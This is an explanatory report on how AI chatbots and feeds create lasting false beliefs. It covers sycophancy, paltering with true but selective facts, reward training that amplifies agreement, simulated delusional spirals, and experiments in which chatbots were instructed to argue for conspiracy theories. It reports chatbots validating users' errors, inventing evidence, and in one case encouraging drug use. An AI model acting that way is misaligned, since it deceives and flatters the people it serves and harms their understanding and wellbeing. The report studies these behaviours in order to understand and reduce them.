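# Chatbots, recommendation feeds and generated propaganda as sources of lasting false beliefs: the evidence and how it is measured

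## What makes a false belief systematic

A false belief is systematic when it comes from an AI system's tendency to mislead in the same direction across many users or conversations, rather than from a single chance error. The systems here are chatbots, social media recommendation feeds, and the language models that propagandists use to write their material. The evidence on whether they produce such beliefs, how often, and how long the beliefs last varies considerably by system and by kind of study.

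Believing one false story is different from holding a systematic false belief. A reader may believe an invented report that a politician has died, then learn the next morning that it was wrong. By contrast, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed that he was living in a false universe and could escape it only by unplugging his mind. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and he cut ties with his family. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people with delusional chats, found signs of a feedback loop in which user and chatbot strengthened each other's false beliefs.

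Fact-checkers find individual claims, test them and publish corrections. But a belief that grew over hundreds of messages may have no single false claim behind it to retract.

A systematic false belief may not require false statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a misleading impression. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that describes an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Hallucination, the more familiar fault, occurs when a language model presents a false statement as fact. Checking individual claims catches hallucinations but misses paltering. In the persuasion experiment of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims scored above 50 for accuracy, on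 a scale that went up to 100. These scores, which the section on measurement covers more fully, don't show what people concluded from the claims.

A chatbot can also fit its errors to the user. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says at the expense of accuracy, so two users with opposite suspicions may both have them confirmed. A false post on a public feed has other readers, some of whom will object, but nobody else reads a chat unless the user shows it to them.

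### Five tests

Five tests separate a systematic false belief from a chance error or a mere change of opinion:

1. The belief is false, meaning that it conflicts with the best available evidence on a matter of fact.
2. The system caused it. Without the system, the user would not have held the belief, or would have held it less firmly.
3. The error runs in one direction.
4. It recurs, across users or across one user's sessions.
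5. It lasts after the conversation or the scrolling has stopped.

The test of falsity excludes changes in attitude, which are all that many persuasion experiments measure. For example, a chatbot that talks somebody into supporting a higher fuel tax has changed an attitude, and no evidence makes that attitude true or false. A false statement by a chatbot also doesn't count by itself, since the user may not believe it.

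Causation is hard to establish from most real-world evidence. Torres's belief was false and persisted over many sessions, but nobody can observe what he would have believed that spring without a chatbot. Experiments address this problem with a control group, which goes through the same study without the treatment, for instance by chatting about an unrelated subject. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, any later difference in belief beyond what chance would produce is due to the treatment.

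*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) shows how misleading a comparison without a randomised control can be. Spiro took 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the human crowd's forecasts with those of three language models. After the launch, the crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). This could be mistaken for the models' influence, but the crowd also moved toward the truth, as crowds do when news comes in, and the models' answers leaned the same way. Once Spiro controlled for the actual outcomes, the remaining association with the models' answers was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This null result is weak, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and because Metaculus forecasters, who were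 far more accurate than any of the three models, are probably among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.

Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are of a false claim. The group that talked to a chatbot averages 56, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 30. The effect is then 6/30, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. The same 0.2 SD could come from everyone moving 6 points, or from a tenth of the users moving 60 points while the rest stayed put. The average is the same in both cases, even though they differ greatly in who ends up badly misled.

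### How chatbots and recommenders work

A company first trains a chatbot's base model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then adjusts it in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it respond to further prompts, scores those responses with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness and safety, and also whether users like the answer. The business that deploys the chatbot (the operator) can add a standing instruction, which users usually can't see. Each reply also depends on that instruction and on the conversation so far, including any mistaken premise the user has introduced.

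A recommender chooses and orders the posts, videos or search results that a user sees. In the usual design, it gathers candidates, predicts how likely the user is to click on, watch or share each one, combines these predictions into a score, and ranks the candidates by score. It then logs what the user does and learns from it. The score ignores accuracy unless the designers add a term for it. If a recommender distorts users' beliefs, it does so through the mix of other people's material it shows them.

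### Four sources of the error

The simplest source of systematic false beliefs is an operator's instruction. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model summarised the facts once under a neutral instruction and once in the role of an institution that wanted, say, more enrolments. Neither instruction called for deceit. The models almost never dropped the unfavourable facts, but in the institutional role the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by between 3.5 and 17 percentage points, depending on the model. All 12 also shifted their wording toward the institution's goal, so that a charge of up to $8,900 might become "just $8,900". This is paltering on an operator's behalf, though Giannouris and colleagues scored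 only the texts and did not ask readers what they believed afterwards.

Training that rewards agreement is a subtler source, because nobody has to intend the result. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to score well with the reward model. For light training pressure β, on prompts that contain a user's mistake, they derive approximately:

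change in agreement = β × covariance(agreement, reward)

Training makes the chatbot more sycophantic if the agreeing answers among its existing replies tend to earn more reward than the correcting ones. To check how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Selecting the best-scoring answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest.

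OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company said that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished, and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

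Feedback training does not explain all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed 13 versions of small open models from base model to release. When a prompt included somebody's claim about the answer, even the base models' answers shifted toward it, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor rather than an unreliable source. When the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right.", base models mostly kept the answer, but every post-trained version dropped it more often than its base did. Training for user satisfaction can also lead models to give false assurances. Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, on products that it had been told lacked a feature the user wanted. It claimed that the feature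 was there in 11.8% of cases before such training and 67.9% afterwards.

Errors can also be systematic because all copies of a model share them, so millions of people may receive the same false claims. Asking another company's chatbot is only a partial check, because different companies' models often make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Spiro also found shared errors in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, but Kim and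 colleagues' finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect that better models' errors will be less alike.

The last source is planted material. A propagandist who publishes the same false claim on many web pages may get it into a model's training data, or into the search results that a chatbot reads before it answers. The chatbot may then repeat the claim in its usual even tone, and readers don't see the shabby website that would have made them suspicious. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists repeated incorrect information in training data, which a propagandist can plant deliberately, among the causes of AI output that reliably misleads. It also lists biased feedback from human raters and deliberate configuration by the developer.

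These sources leave different patterns, which affects how to test for direction. An operator's instruction, a planted claim and a shared error all push everyone the same way, though only the first two serve somebody's interest. Sycophancy pushes each user toward what that user already thinks, so researchers have to measure its direction against the user's starting point. A study that averaged over users with opposite views could report no effect even though both halves of the sample had moved further from the evidence on whatever they had wrong.

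### Why deception is too narrow a word

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An AI system meets this definition if it regularly produces false beliefs and does so because it was optimised for something else, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. It need not literally have beliefs or goals. They therefore count sycophancy as deception, and even a language model's repetition of common misconceptions, since training rewarded the model for predicting text and not for being right. They acknowledge that some readers will object to including those cases.

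A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), narrows the definition to false beliefs that secure "self-beneficial outcomes" for the system. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, define deception more broadly, as any false, inaccurate or misleading output. The 220 ChatGPT users in their survey most often reported oversimplified and outdated information.

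This report has to cover more than Park and colleagues' definition, because a system can cause systematic false beliefs even when its training aims only at truth. A chatbot trained only for accuracy, but on medical sources that have since turned out to be wrong, would give thousands of patients the same mistaken advice. The resulting beliefs could pass all five tests. Intent and optimisation matter for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, but we can establish that a system caused a false belief without showing either. In a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that reports only true facts and has no goal of convincing anyone still leads some users to become confident in false beliefs. The next section covers their model and the related one in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026).

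### An early argument that such beliefs would stick

In 2023 the psychologist Celeste Kidd and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in the journal *Science* that false beliefs from generative AI would be unusually hard to undo. They drew on earlier research showing that people, even young children, form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when the source seems confident and knowledgeable. Human speakers signal doubt by hesitating or saying "I think", whereas the models of the time answered everything in the same fluent way. Repeated exposure to a false statement also makes people believe it more, even when it contradicts something they already knew.

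Their most distinctive argument was that people question a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when they are most open to influence. Once they have an answer, they become less curious and give later evidence less weight than they would have before asking. If many users receive the same wrong answer, they can keep passing it to one another after the developer has fixed the model. Park and colleagues also warned that year of persistent false beliefs, which they attributed to sycophancy and imitation.

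This was still a hypothesis. The experiments behind it studied children learning from adults and people reading repeated statements, and none followed chatbot users to see whether a false belief persisted after a correction. Kidd and Birhane called for studies that would measure the effect. Some of their premises are now dated, since chatbots hedge at least some of their answers and often link to sources. Users may also be warier than Kidd and Birhane assumed. Zhan and colleagues' respondents said they grew more cautious after catching ChatGPT in an error, although they came to trust it more as they found it useful. They could only report the errors they noticed, however. If people hold firmly to beliefs they get from a source that seems confident and knowledgeable, an accurate chatbot should be able to instill true beliefs as firmly as an inaccurate one instills false ones. Later experiments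 tested both predictions.

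## Mathematical models of how agreement misleads a rational user

Kidd and Birhane's argument rested on human psychology, so it left open whether a perfect reasoner could also be misled. Two mathematical models from February 2026 suggest that one could. The hypothetical users in both models follow the rules of probability exactly but can still become confident of a falsehood, because the evidence they get from a chatbot depends on what they already think.

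### Bayes' rule and the source of the evidence

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how a rational person revises a belief when evidence comes in. It is easiest to follow in odds. A claim that somebody considers 50% likely has odds of 1 to 1, and a claim at 75% has odds of 3 to 1. The person works out how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiplies the odds by that ratio:

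new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability if false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that red wine gives them headaches. A headache would follow wine on 60% of evenings if they are right and on 40% if they are wrong. One headache after wine multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which raises the belief from 50% to 60%. A second raises it to 69%.

Now suppose the person relies on a friend's reports, and the friend mentions only the evenings that ended in a headache. Some evenings would end that way whatever the truth, so each report should count for much less. Bayes' rule gives the right answer if the person knows about the friend's habit. If they don't, they will keep multiplying by 1.5, and their belief will drift away from the facts even though their arithmetic is correct.

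### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths model a user who is trying to work out how something behaves and tells a chatbot their current guess, h*. The chatbot then produces examples that would be typical if h* were true, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world.

When a chatbot gives examples typical of a guess h*, those examples are, on average, more probable under h* than under any rival guess that predicts something different. Each round of updating therefore tends to raise the user's confidence in h*, whether or not h* is true, because the chatbot didn't sample the examples from the world.

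Across many users, however, the average belief stays where it was. Write p(h) for the users' initial belief in a hypothesis h, and suppose that they voice each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so that a hypothesis with 30% belief comes up in 30% of chats. An example d then turns up with overall frequency

p(d) = Σ p(d | h) × p(h), summing over hypotheses,

which is just how often the users expected to see it. The average belief in h after the example is

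Σ p(d) × p(h | d) = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h), summing over examples.

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible examples add up to 1.

Suppose a hundred users are undecided between explanations A and B, and fifty ask about each. After enough examples, those who asked about A are nearly certain of A, and the others are nearly certain of B. Half of the users are now confidently wrong, even though the average belief in A is still 50%.

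Whether the average belief stays the same depends on how people choose what to ask about. If all hundred users were 70% sure of A and asked about A, they would all become nearly certain of it, and the average would climb toward 100% even if A were false. The more robust result is that users become more confident whether or not they are right.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to find the rule behind them. In this version the rule was even numbers, but a natural guess is "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 supports that guess, while one that offers 36, 4, 18 shows that it is too narrow, even though both triples fit the true rule.

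The experiment's 557 participants used chatbots that supplied examples in different ways. Of those who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instruction. Batista and Griffiths also asked participants to rate how likely their current guess was to be right. Between the first and third rounds, that rating rose by 5.4 points among users of the ordinary chatbot and by 9.5 points among users of a chatbot told to confirm their guess, a difference small enough to be chance. It fell by 20.6 points when the chatbot was told to offer counterexamples, and by 56.8 points with random numbers, which mostly broke whatever rule participants had in mind.

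An ordinary chatbot therefore behaved much like a deliberately confirming one, as the model predicts. The rise of 5.4 points is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The larger effect was that people did not lose confidence in their guesses when they should have.

Drop-out differed between the conditions, and the confidence analysis covers only 512 of the 557 participants, so the people who finished one version may not match those who finished another. This is unlikely to explain the whole fivefold gap in discovery but could change its size. The gap also comes from comparing a chatbot with random examples, and few people have a source of random examples in ordinary life. Wason's original puzzle showed that people tend to look for confirming cases even without a chatbot.

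It is also unclear whether the chatbot's behaviour came from training that rewards agreement. Batista and Griffiths list several possible explanations, including that somebody who states a rule and asks for help may seem to want examples of that rule. The study also involved low stakes and a subject, even numbers, that participants had not cared about beforehand.

### A simulated spiral

Chandra and colleagues model a whole conversation about a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe. The simulated user starts at 50%. Each round then runs as follows:

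1. The user voices an opinion, choosing a side with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot receives two data points about the world. Each favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false answer with probability 2/5.
3. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, the chatbot gives whichever reply most strengthens the opinion that the user has just voiced, and may invent a data point to do so. Otherwise it reports one of the two data points at random.
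4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every setting of π. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer.

Reaching that threshold takes only twelve more messages for the false side than for the true side. Each message multiplies the odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5, in one direction or the other. A margin of eleven messages brings the odds to about 86 to 1, just short of 99%, and a margin of twelve brings them to about 130 to 1. In a conversation of 100 rounds, 56 messages for the falsehood and 44 against it are enough.

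An impartial chatbot (π = 0) rarely produces such a run, because only 40% of its messages favour the falsehood. The chance that these messages ever get twelve ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. When a chatbot always validates the user and can make things up (π = 1), its messages don't depend on the truth. The user's first opinion is equally likely to be true or false, and the chatbot reinforces it either way, so about half of all users spiral into the falsehood. The other half become just as sure of the truth, but their confidence is equally unjustified.

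### Why a ban on false statements does not prevent it

Chandra and colleagues then barred the chatbot from inventing anything. When it validates, it can only pick whichever of its two genuine data points better supports the user's opinion. This paltering works better than one might expect. Each data point has a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth, so both do in only 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, the chatbot can offer a user who has voiced the false opinion a true fact that supports it.

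The same rule helps a user who voices the true opinion, because they hear a fact for the false side in only 16% of rounds. The table is calculated directly from these rules and assumes that the user trusts the chatbot completely.

| Chatbot | Messages for the false side when the user voices the falsehood | Messages for the false side when the user voices the truth | Users who reach 99% confidence in the falsehood |
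|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Always validates, true facts only | 64% | 16% | about 15% |
| Always validates, may invent | 100% | 0% | about 50% |

For an undecided user, the truthful but selective chatbot is no worse than the impartial one, since the average of 64% and 16% is 40%. But if by chance the user receives three more messages for the false side than for the true side, their confidence in the falsehood rises above about 71%. Beyond that point they voice it so often that most messages support it, and the conversation tends to make them still more confident.

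In the simulations, the truthful chatbot caused fewer spirals than the inventing one, but the rate still rose with π, and the increase was detectable even at π = 0.1. Eliminating hallucination would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it. The remaining risk depends on how many facts the chatbot can choose from. With two data points per round, the truthful chatbot finds something agreeable 64% of the time, and with five it would do so 92% of the time. On a real topic, a chatbot with a search engine has far more than five facts to choose from.

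### The warned user

The user so far is rational only in a limited sense, since they calculate correctly from wrong assumptions about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. This user starts out treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then learns about π and the disputed fact together.

A user who knew that a truthful chatbot always picked the agreeable fact would multiply the odds of their belief by only 1.31 on hearing a confirmation. They would divide the odds by 2.25 on hearing a contradiction, because it would show that both data points went against the belief.

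Warned users spiralled much less often than unwarned users at every value of π. When the chatbot could invent facts, warned users still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot for π between 0.1 and 0.5. Their rate declined from 0.6 upward because blatant flattery is easy to detect. A chatbot limited to true facts misled warned users more than one that could invent them, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them. Users who recognised that a chatbot was highly sycophantic discounted what it told them, and their belief stayed near 50%, so they avoided the falsehood but did not learn the truth.

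"Significantly above the baseline" can describe a tiny difference here, since 10,000 simulations are enough to detect one. Someone whose picture of the source is correct, even if it includes uncertainty about π, is well calibrated, so they are wrong about once in every hundred times they reach 99% confidence. Averaged over the values of π that they consider possible, at most about 1% of warned users can therefore ever become 99% sure of the falsehood. The rate can be higher at a particular π, but the dramatic rates occur among users who trust the chatbot to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases are small, and reply that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

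That reply depends on a real-world rate, which a simulation can't supply. The simulations show that, under the stated rules, sycophancy is enough to cause a spiral even when the user is neither gullible nor mentally ill.

### Whether users can subtract the flattery

Some economists are more optimistic about people's ability to allow for bias. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) model users who correct for sycophantic advice. If a chatbot always rates a business plan two points too high, a user who knows this subtracts two points and gets an honest rating. In this model, more sycophancy distorts users' choices only when they don't know about it or when it exceeds what they are used to.

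Their experiment, which a later section covers, fits this account. Chatbots mostly gave people arguments for the side they already favoured, yet chatting narrowed the gap between people who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 SD. However, the experiment measured what people decided, and most of the tasks had no objectively right answer, so it does not directly test whether sycophancy creates false beliefs.

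The models give different results because they describe different kinds of bias. A user can subtract a constant bias, but cannot recover a fact that the chatbot never mentioned, and can at best infer from the omission that there may have been one. The kind of bias that better describes real chatbots probably depends on the question. An inflated essay rating resembles a constant bias, whereas a one-sided history of a conspiracy theory resembles selective omission.

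### Evidence from outside the chat

Chandra and colleagues' user has no source but the chatbot. Nobody in the simulation reads a newspaper, asks a sister or runs a test. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add an outside source, using equations that physicists apply to systems with feedback. They track the user's leaning H, which is the logarithm of the odds on the delusional view. Zero means undecided. If the user has no natural bias toward either side, and no outside evidence comes in, the leaning changes at the rate

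aH − 2r sinh(H)

The term aH is the feedback. Its strength, a, combines how much the chatbot echoes the user with how much the user responds to flattery. The other term, of strength r, pulls the user back toward indecision, and it grows steeply as the belief becomes more extreme. When a is less than 2r, any leaning fades. When a is greater than 2r, indecision is unstable, and a slight leaning either way grows until the two terms balance.

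That balance puts a ceiling on the user's confidence that Chandra and colleagues' model lacks. With feedback at twice the tipping point, confidence settles at about 90%, and reaching 99% takes feedback at roughly eleven times the tipping point. Whether a sycophantic chatbot produces a firm opinion or an unshakeable delusion thus depends heavily on whether beliefs weaken without reinforcement, which neither model is designed to measure.

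In the model, outside evidence also pushes the user toward the objective view, and if it is strong enough, it brings back even an entrenched user. But if the chatbot selects evidence to suit the user, the evidence pushes the user whichever way they already lean and becomes part of the feedback, so the correction has to come from a source the chatbot does not control. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that anyone can test for this by opening several separate chats on the same question, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest, and seeing whether the evidence changes sides too.

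### Why a company might gain from misreporting

In all these models the chatbot's sycophancy is a given. Two others from later in 2026 ask when it would pay.

Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, consider an emotional support chatbot whose developer profits when users keep chatting. Each user either needs support or doesn't. The user starts with a probability p of needing it, continues only if that probability reaches a threshold x, and knows how often the chatbot misreports. If p is below x, the developer does best to have the chatbot tell everyone who needs support that they need it, along with this share of those who don't:

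p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

With p = 20% and x = 50%, the formula gives 25% as the share of healthy users the chatbot can mislead. Out of 100 users, it correctly tells 20 that they need support and wrongly tells another 20 the same. Anyone who hears this message has an even chance of needing support, which is just enough to keep them chatting. Engagement is twice what an honest chatbot would get. If users had to be 80% sure they needed support before continuing, the chatbot could mislead only about 6% of the healthy ones. It must also misreport less when users have some independent sense of how they are doing.

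Pahuja and colleagues' conclusion that the deception does not leave users worse off holds only in comparison with a chatbot that tells them nothing. On their payoff scale, the user in this example expects 0.4 with either the silent or the misreporting chatbot and 0.5 with an honest one. Users in the model also know the chatbot's policy, so they are right on average about what a message means. Real users who took "you need support" at face value would be wrong half the time.

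In that model the developer profits directly from engagement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that a company may have reason to make its chatbot sycophantic even if it gains nothing from agreement. For example, the company might advertise superb results in mathematics and want the chatbot to seem equally reliable on tax law, where it is weaker. A user who expects a $200 tax refund asks the chatbot how large it will be, and the chatbot's best estimate is $500. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's expectation than the best estimate is, such as $400, and exaggerated if it is further away, such as $600.

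If users never checked answers, the company would make its chatbot exaggerate. A very accurate chatbot relies on its own evidence and often gives answers far from what users expect, so a weaker one looks better if it does the same. Some exaggeration remains if users check every answer with the same probability. But people may accept an answer that matches their expectations and look up one that surprises them. Because checks tend to expose a weaker chatbot, the company then gains by keeping answers close to what users expect, since fewer people check those. When the probability of checking rises steeply enough with surprise, every optimal policy makes at least some answers sycophantic.

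This would make sycophancy vary by subject. It would disappear both where the chatbot is as good as advertised and where it knows almost nothing. If Cheng and Reshidi are right, removing users' approval ratings from training would not remove the whole incentive. But they offer no evidence that any company trains its chatbot this way. Their model also assumes, like that of Pahuja and colleagues, that users know the chatbot's policy, so explaining lasting false beliefs would still require a model of users who don't know it.

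### Putting a number on π

Knowing how often real chatbots validate errors would help connect the simulations to the world, but nobody has measured π itself. The nearest recent figures come from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model played users who repeated themselves, pleaded or pushed back over five exchanges. Across 390 conversations per chatbot, the share with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

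If each of the five replies had the same independent chance of failing, those shares would mean that 6% to 19% of replies failed. Chandra and colleagues' simulated spirals begin to increase at around that level. The conversion is crude because nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so the chance of failure is not constant. Pulipaka and colleagues also designed the scenarios to provoke failures, and they counted excessive praise and unwise advice, which need not involve any false claim about the world. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the failure rate to 22.3% or less for every chatbot, so π depends on the operator as well as the chatbot.

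A simulation also needs assumptions about how users respond, and the best evidence for these comes from people who have already spiralled. *The Dynamics of Delusion* compared two statistical models of their chat logs and found that one with influence in both directions fitted far better than one with influence only from user to chatbot. This supports the feedback that the mathematical models assume, but such logs cannot show how many other people had similar conversations and kept their doubts.

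## Experiments in which a chatbot is told to mislead or to correct

Experiments can avoid the limits of both simulations and chat logs if researchers choose which side the chatbot argues and randomly assign people to a side. The experiments in this section measure how far a chatbot can move a belief when instructed to, not how often chatbots mislead people without such an instruction.

### One conspiracy theory, argued both ways

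Four experiments in 2026, with 3,996 American participants in total, directly compared misleading people with correcting them. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. People sent four or five messages on average, and the typical conversation took between five and ten minutes. Everyone rated the theory again immediately afterwards.

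The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. Average belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The second experiment, with 814 new participants, gave the same instructions to ordinary GPT-4o. This version was also about as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards did not stop it from arguing for a conspiracy theory. These results fit Kidd and Birhane's argument, which implies that a fluent and confident source should be able to instill true and false beliefs equally well.

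In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers no longer allowed the chatbot to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was as effective as before at correcting people, but its misleading effect shrank to a little under 5 points.

Part of that drop arose because the chatbot did not really try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to. Often it began by arguing for the theory, introduced accurate information, and ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. Since the overall average was an increase of a little under 5 points, the other 85% must have raised belief by about 8 points. So a chatbot that kept arguing for the false theory while following the instruction to be accurate still had more than half of the 13.6-point effect.

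The researchers did not randomly assign people between these experiments, and the third group was about eleven years younger on average than the first two. But a difference in how easily the groups could be persuaded probably doesn't explain the result, because it should have changed the correcting effect too.

The fourth experiment gave each of 1,272 people one of four newer models with their ordinary safeguards: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2. All four models were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories and mostly argued against them. Among the models willing to argue either side, the researchers found that arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. All four models have since been overtaken, but the experiment shows that a developer can build a capable chatbot that refuses to promote such theories. OpenAI's earlier model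 had not refused.

### What participants thought of the chatbot, and what they would post

In the GPT-4o experiments, people who heard the chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger than did people who heard it argue against one. They also rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. Training a chatbot on ratings like these would reward the version that misled people.

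Correcting had a larger effect than misleading on two other measures. Belief changes of 40 points or more were more common when the chatbot was correcting. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the chat and said how likely they would be to share it. The posts changed a great deal after a correcting chat but hardly at all after a misleading one.

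The result about posts has at least two possible explanations. People may have become more inclined to believe the theory but remained embarrassed to say so in public, in which case anyone who looked for the effect on social media would miss it. Or they may have moved a slider without becoming convinced enough to act. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody actually posted anything.

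Every participant who had talked to a misleading chatbot then read a notice that it might have used false information, and had a second conversation with a fresh copy of GPT-4o. This copy was given the full transcript of the first chat and told to rebut each false claim. In the GPT-4o experiments, belief typically ended up lower than before the study began. These are about the best conditions a correction could have, and someone misled at home would have none of them. The correction came within minutes, addressed exactly what the person had heard, and followed a warning about the first chatbot.

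### Why belief rose when most claims were accurate

The researchers had language models extract the factual claims from each conversation, and a model with web access scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). In the first experiment, 19.7% of the claims made in favour of conspiracy theories scored below 40, compared with 10.0% of those made against. So even a chatbot allowed to invent evidence relied mostly on accurate claims. When the chatbot was told to be truthful, conversations on both sides averaged about 90, and belief in the theories still rose.

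The most likely explanation is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A chatbot arguing that the moon landings were faked can truthfully say that NASA erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, and leave out that good copies of the footage survive. The erasure is mildly suspicious on its own but means very little once the reader knows about the copies. Anyone who takes ten such facts for a fair sample of the evidence will overestimate how likely the theory is. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot could report only true facts, but it misled its users in the same way by choosing which ones to report.

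Conversations in the top quarter for accuracy still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three GPT-4o experiments, so the effect didn't depend on many false claims. This comparison is weaker than the randomised ones because nobody assigned conversations to be accurate. Some theories have more true facts supporting them, which may make them both easier to argue accurately and easier to believe.

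The accuracy scores are also imperfect, since the model that checked the claims could get some of them wrong, and scoring claims one at a time misses whatever the chatbot left out.

### How much of the 13.6 points is false belief

None of the four experiments had an untreated group. Because people were randomly assigned, the gap between the results of the misleading and correcting chatbots, 25.7 points with the first version of GPT-4o, is a sound estimate of the difference between their effects. It is less clear how much each chatbot contributed to that gap. If people's ratings would have fallen by 3 points anyway, say because describing their doubts made them more sceptical, then the misleading chatbot raised belief by 16.6 points and the correcting one lowered it by only 9.1. The finding that misleading and correcting are equally powerful therefore depends on assuming that ratings would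 not otherwise have changed.

The participants chosen had rated their belief at 50, so they had room to move either way and had not committed to a view. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who firmly reject a conspiracy theory or already believe one.

The theories were also not all false. Participants chose their own, and the common choices included the idea that COVID-19 began in a laboratory, which the evidence has not settled. Nearly half of the descriptions fitted no common topic. A rise in belief in these theories is therefore mostly, but not entirely, a rise in false belief.

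The researchers measured the misleading effect within minutes and then, for good ethical reasons, corrected it, so the design could not show whether participants would have stayed misled. The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that a chatbot can shift beliefs in a chosen direction, but no evidence that the shift lasts.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political arguments

A much larger project found that what makes a chatbot more persuasive often also makes it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements of opinion on the issue. A control group had no persuasive conversation.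 The team also scored 466,769 factual claims from the conversations for accuracy, again using a language model that could search the web.

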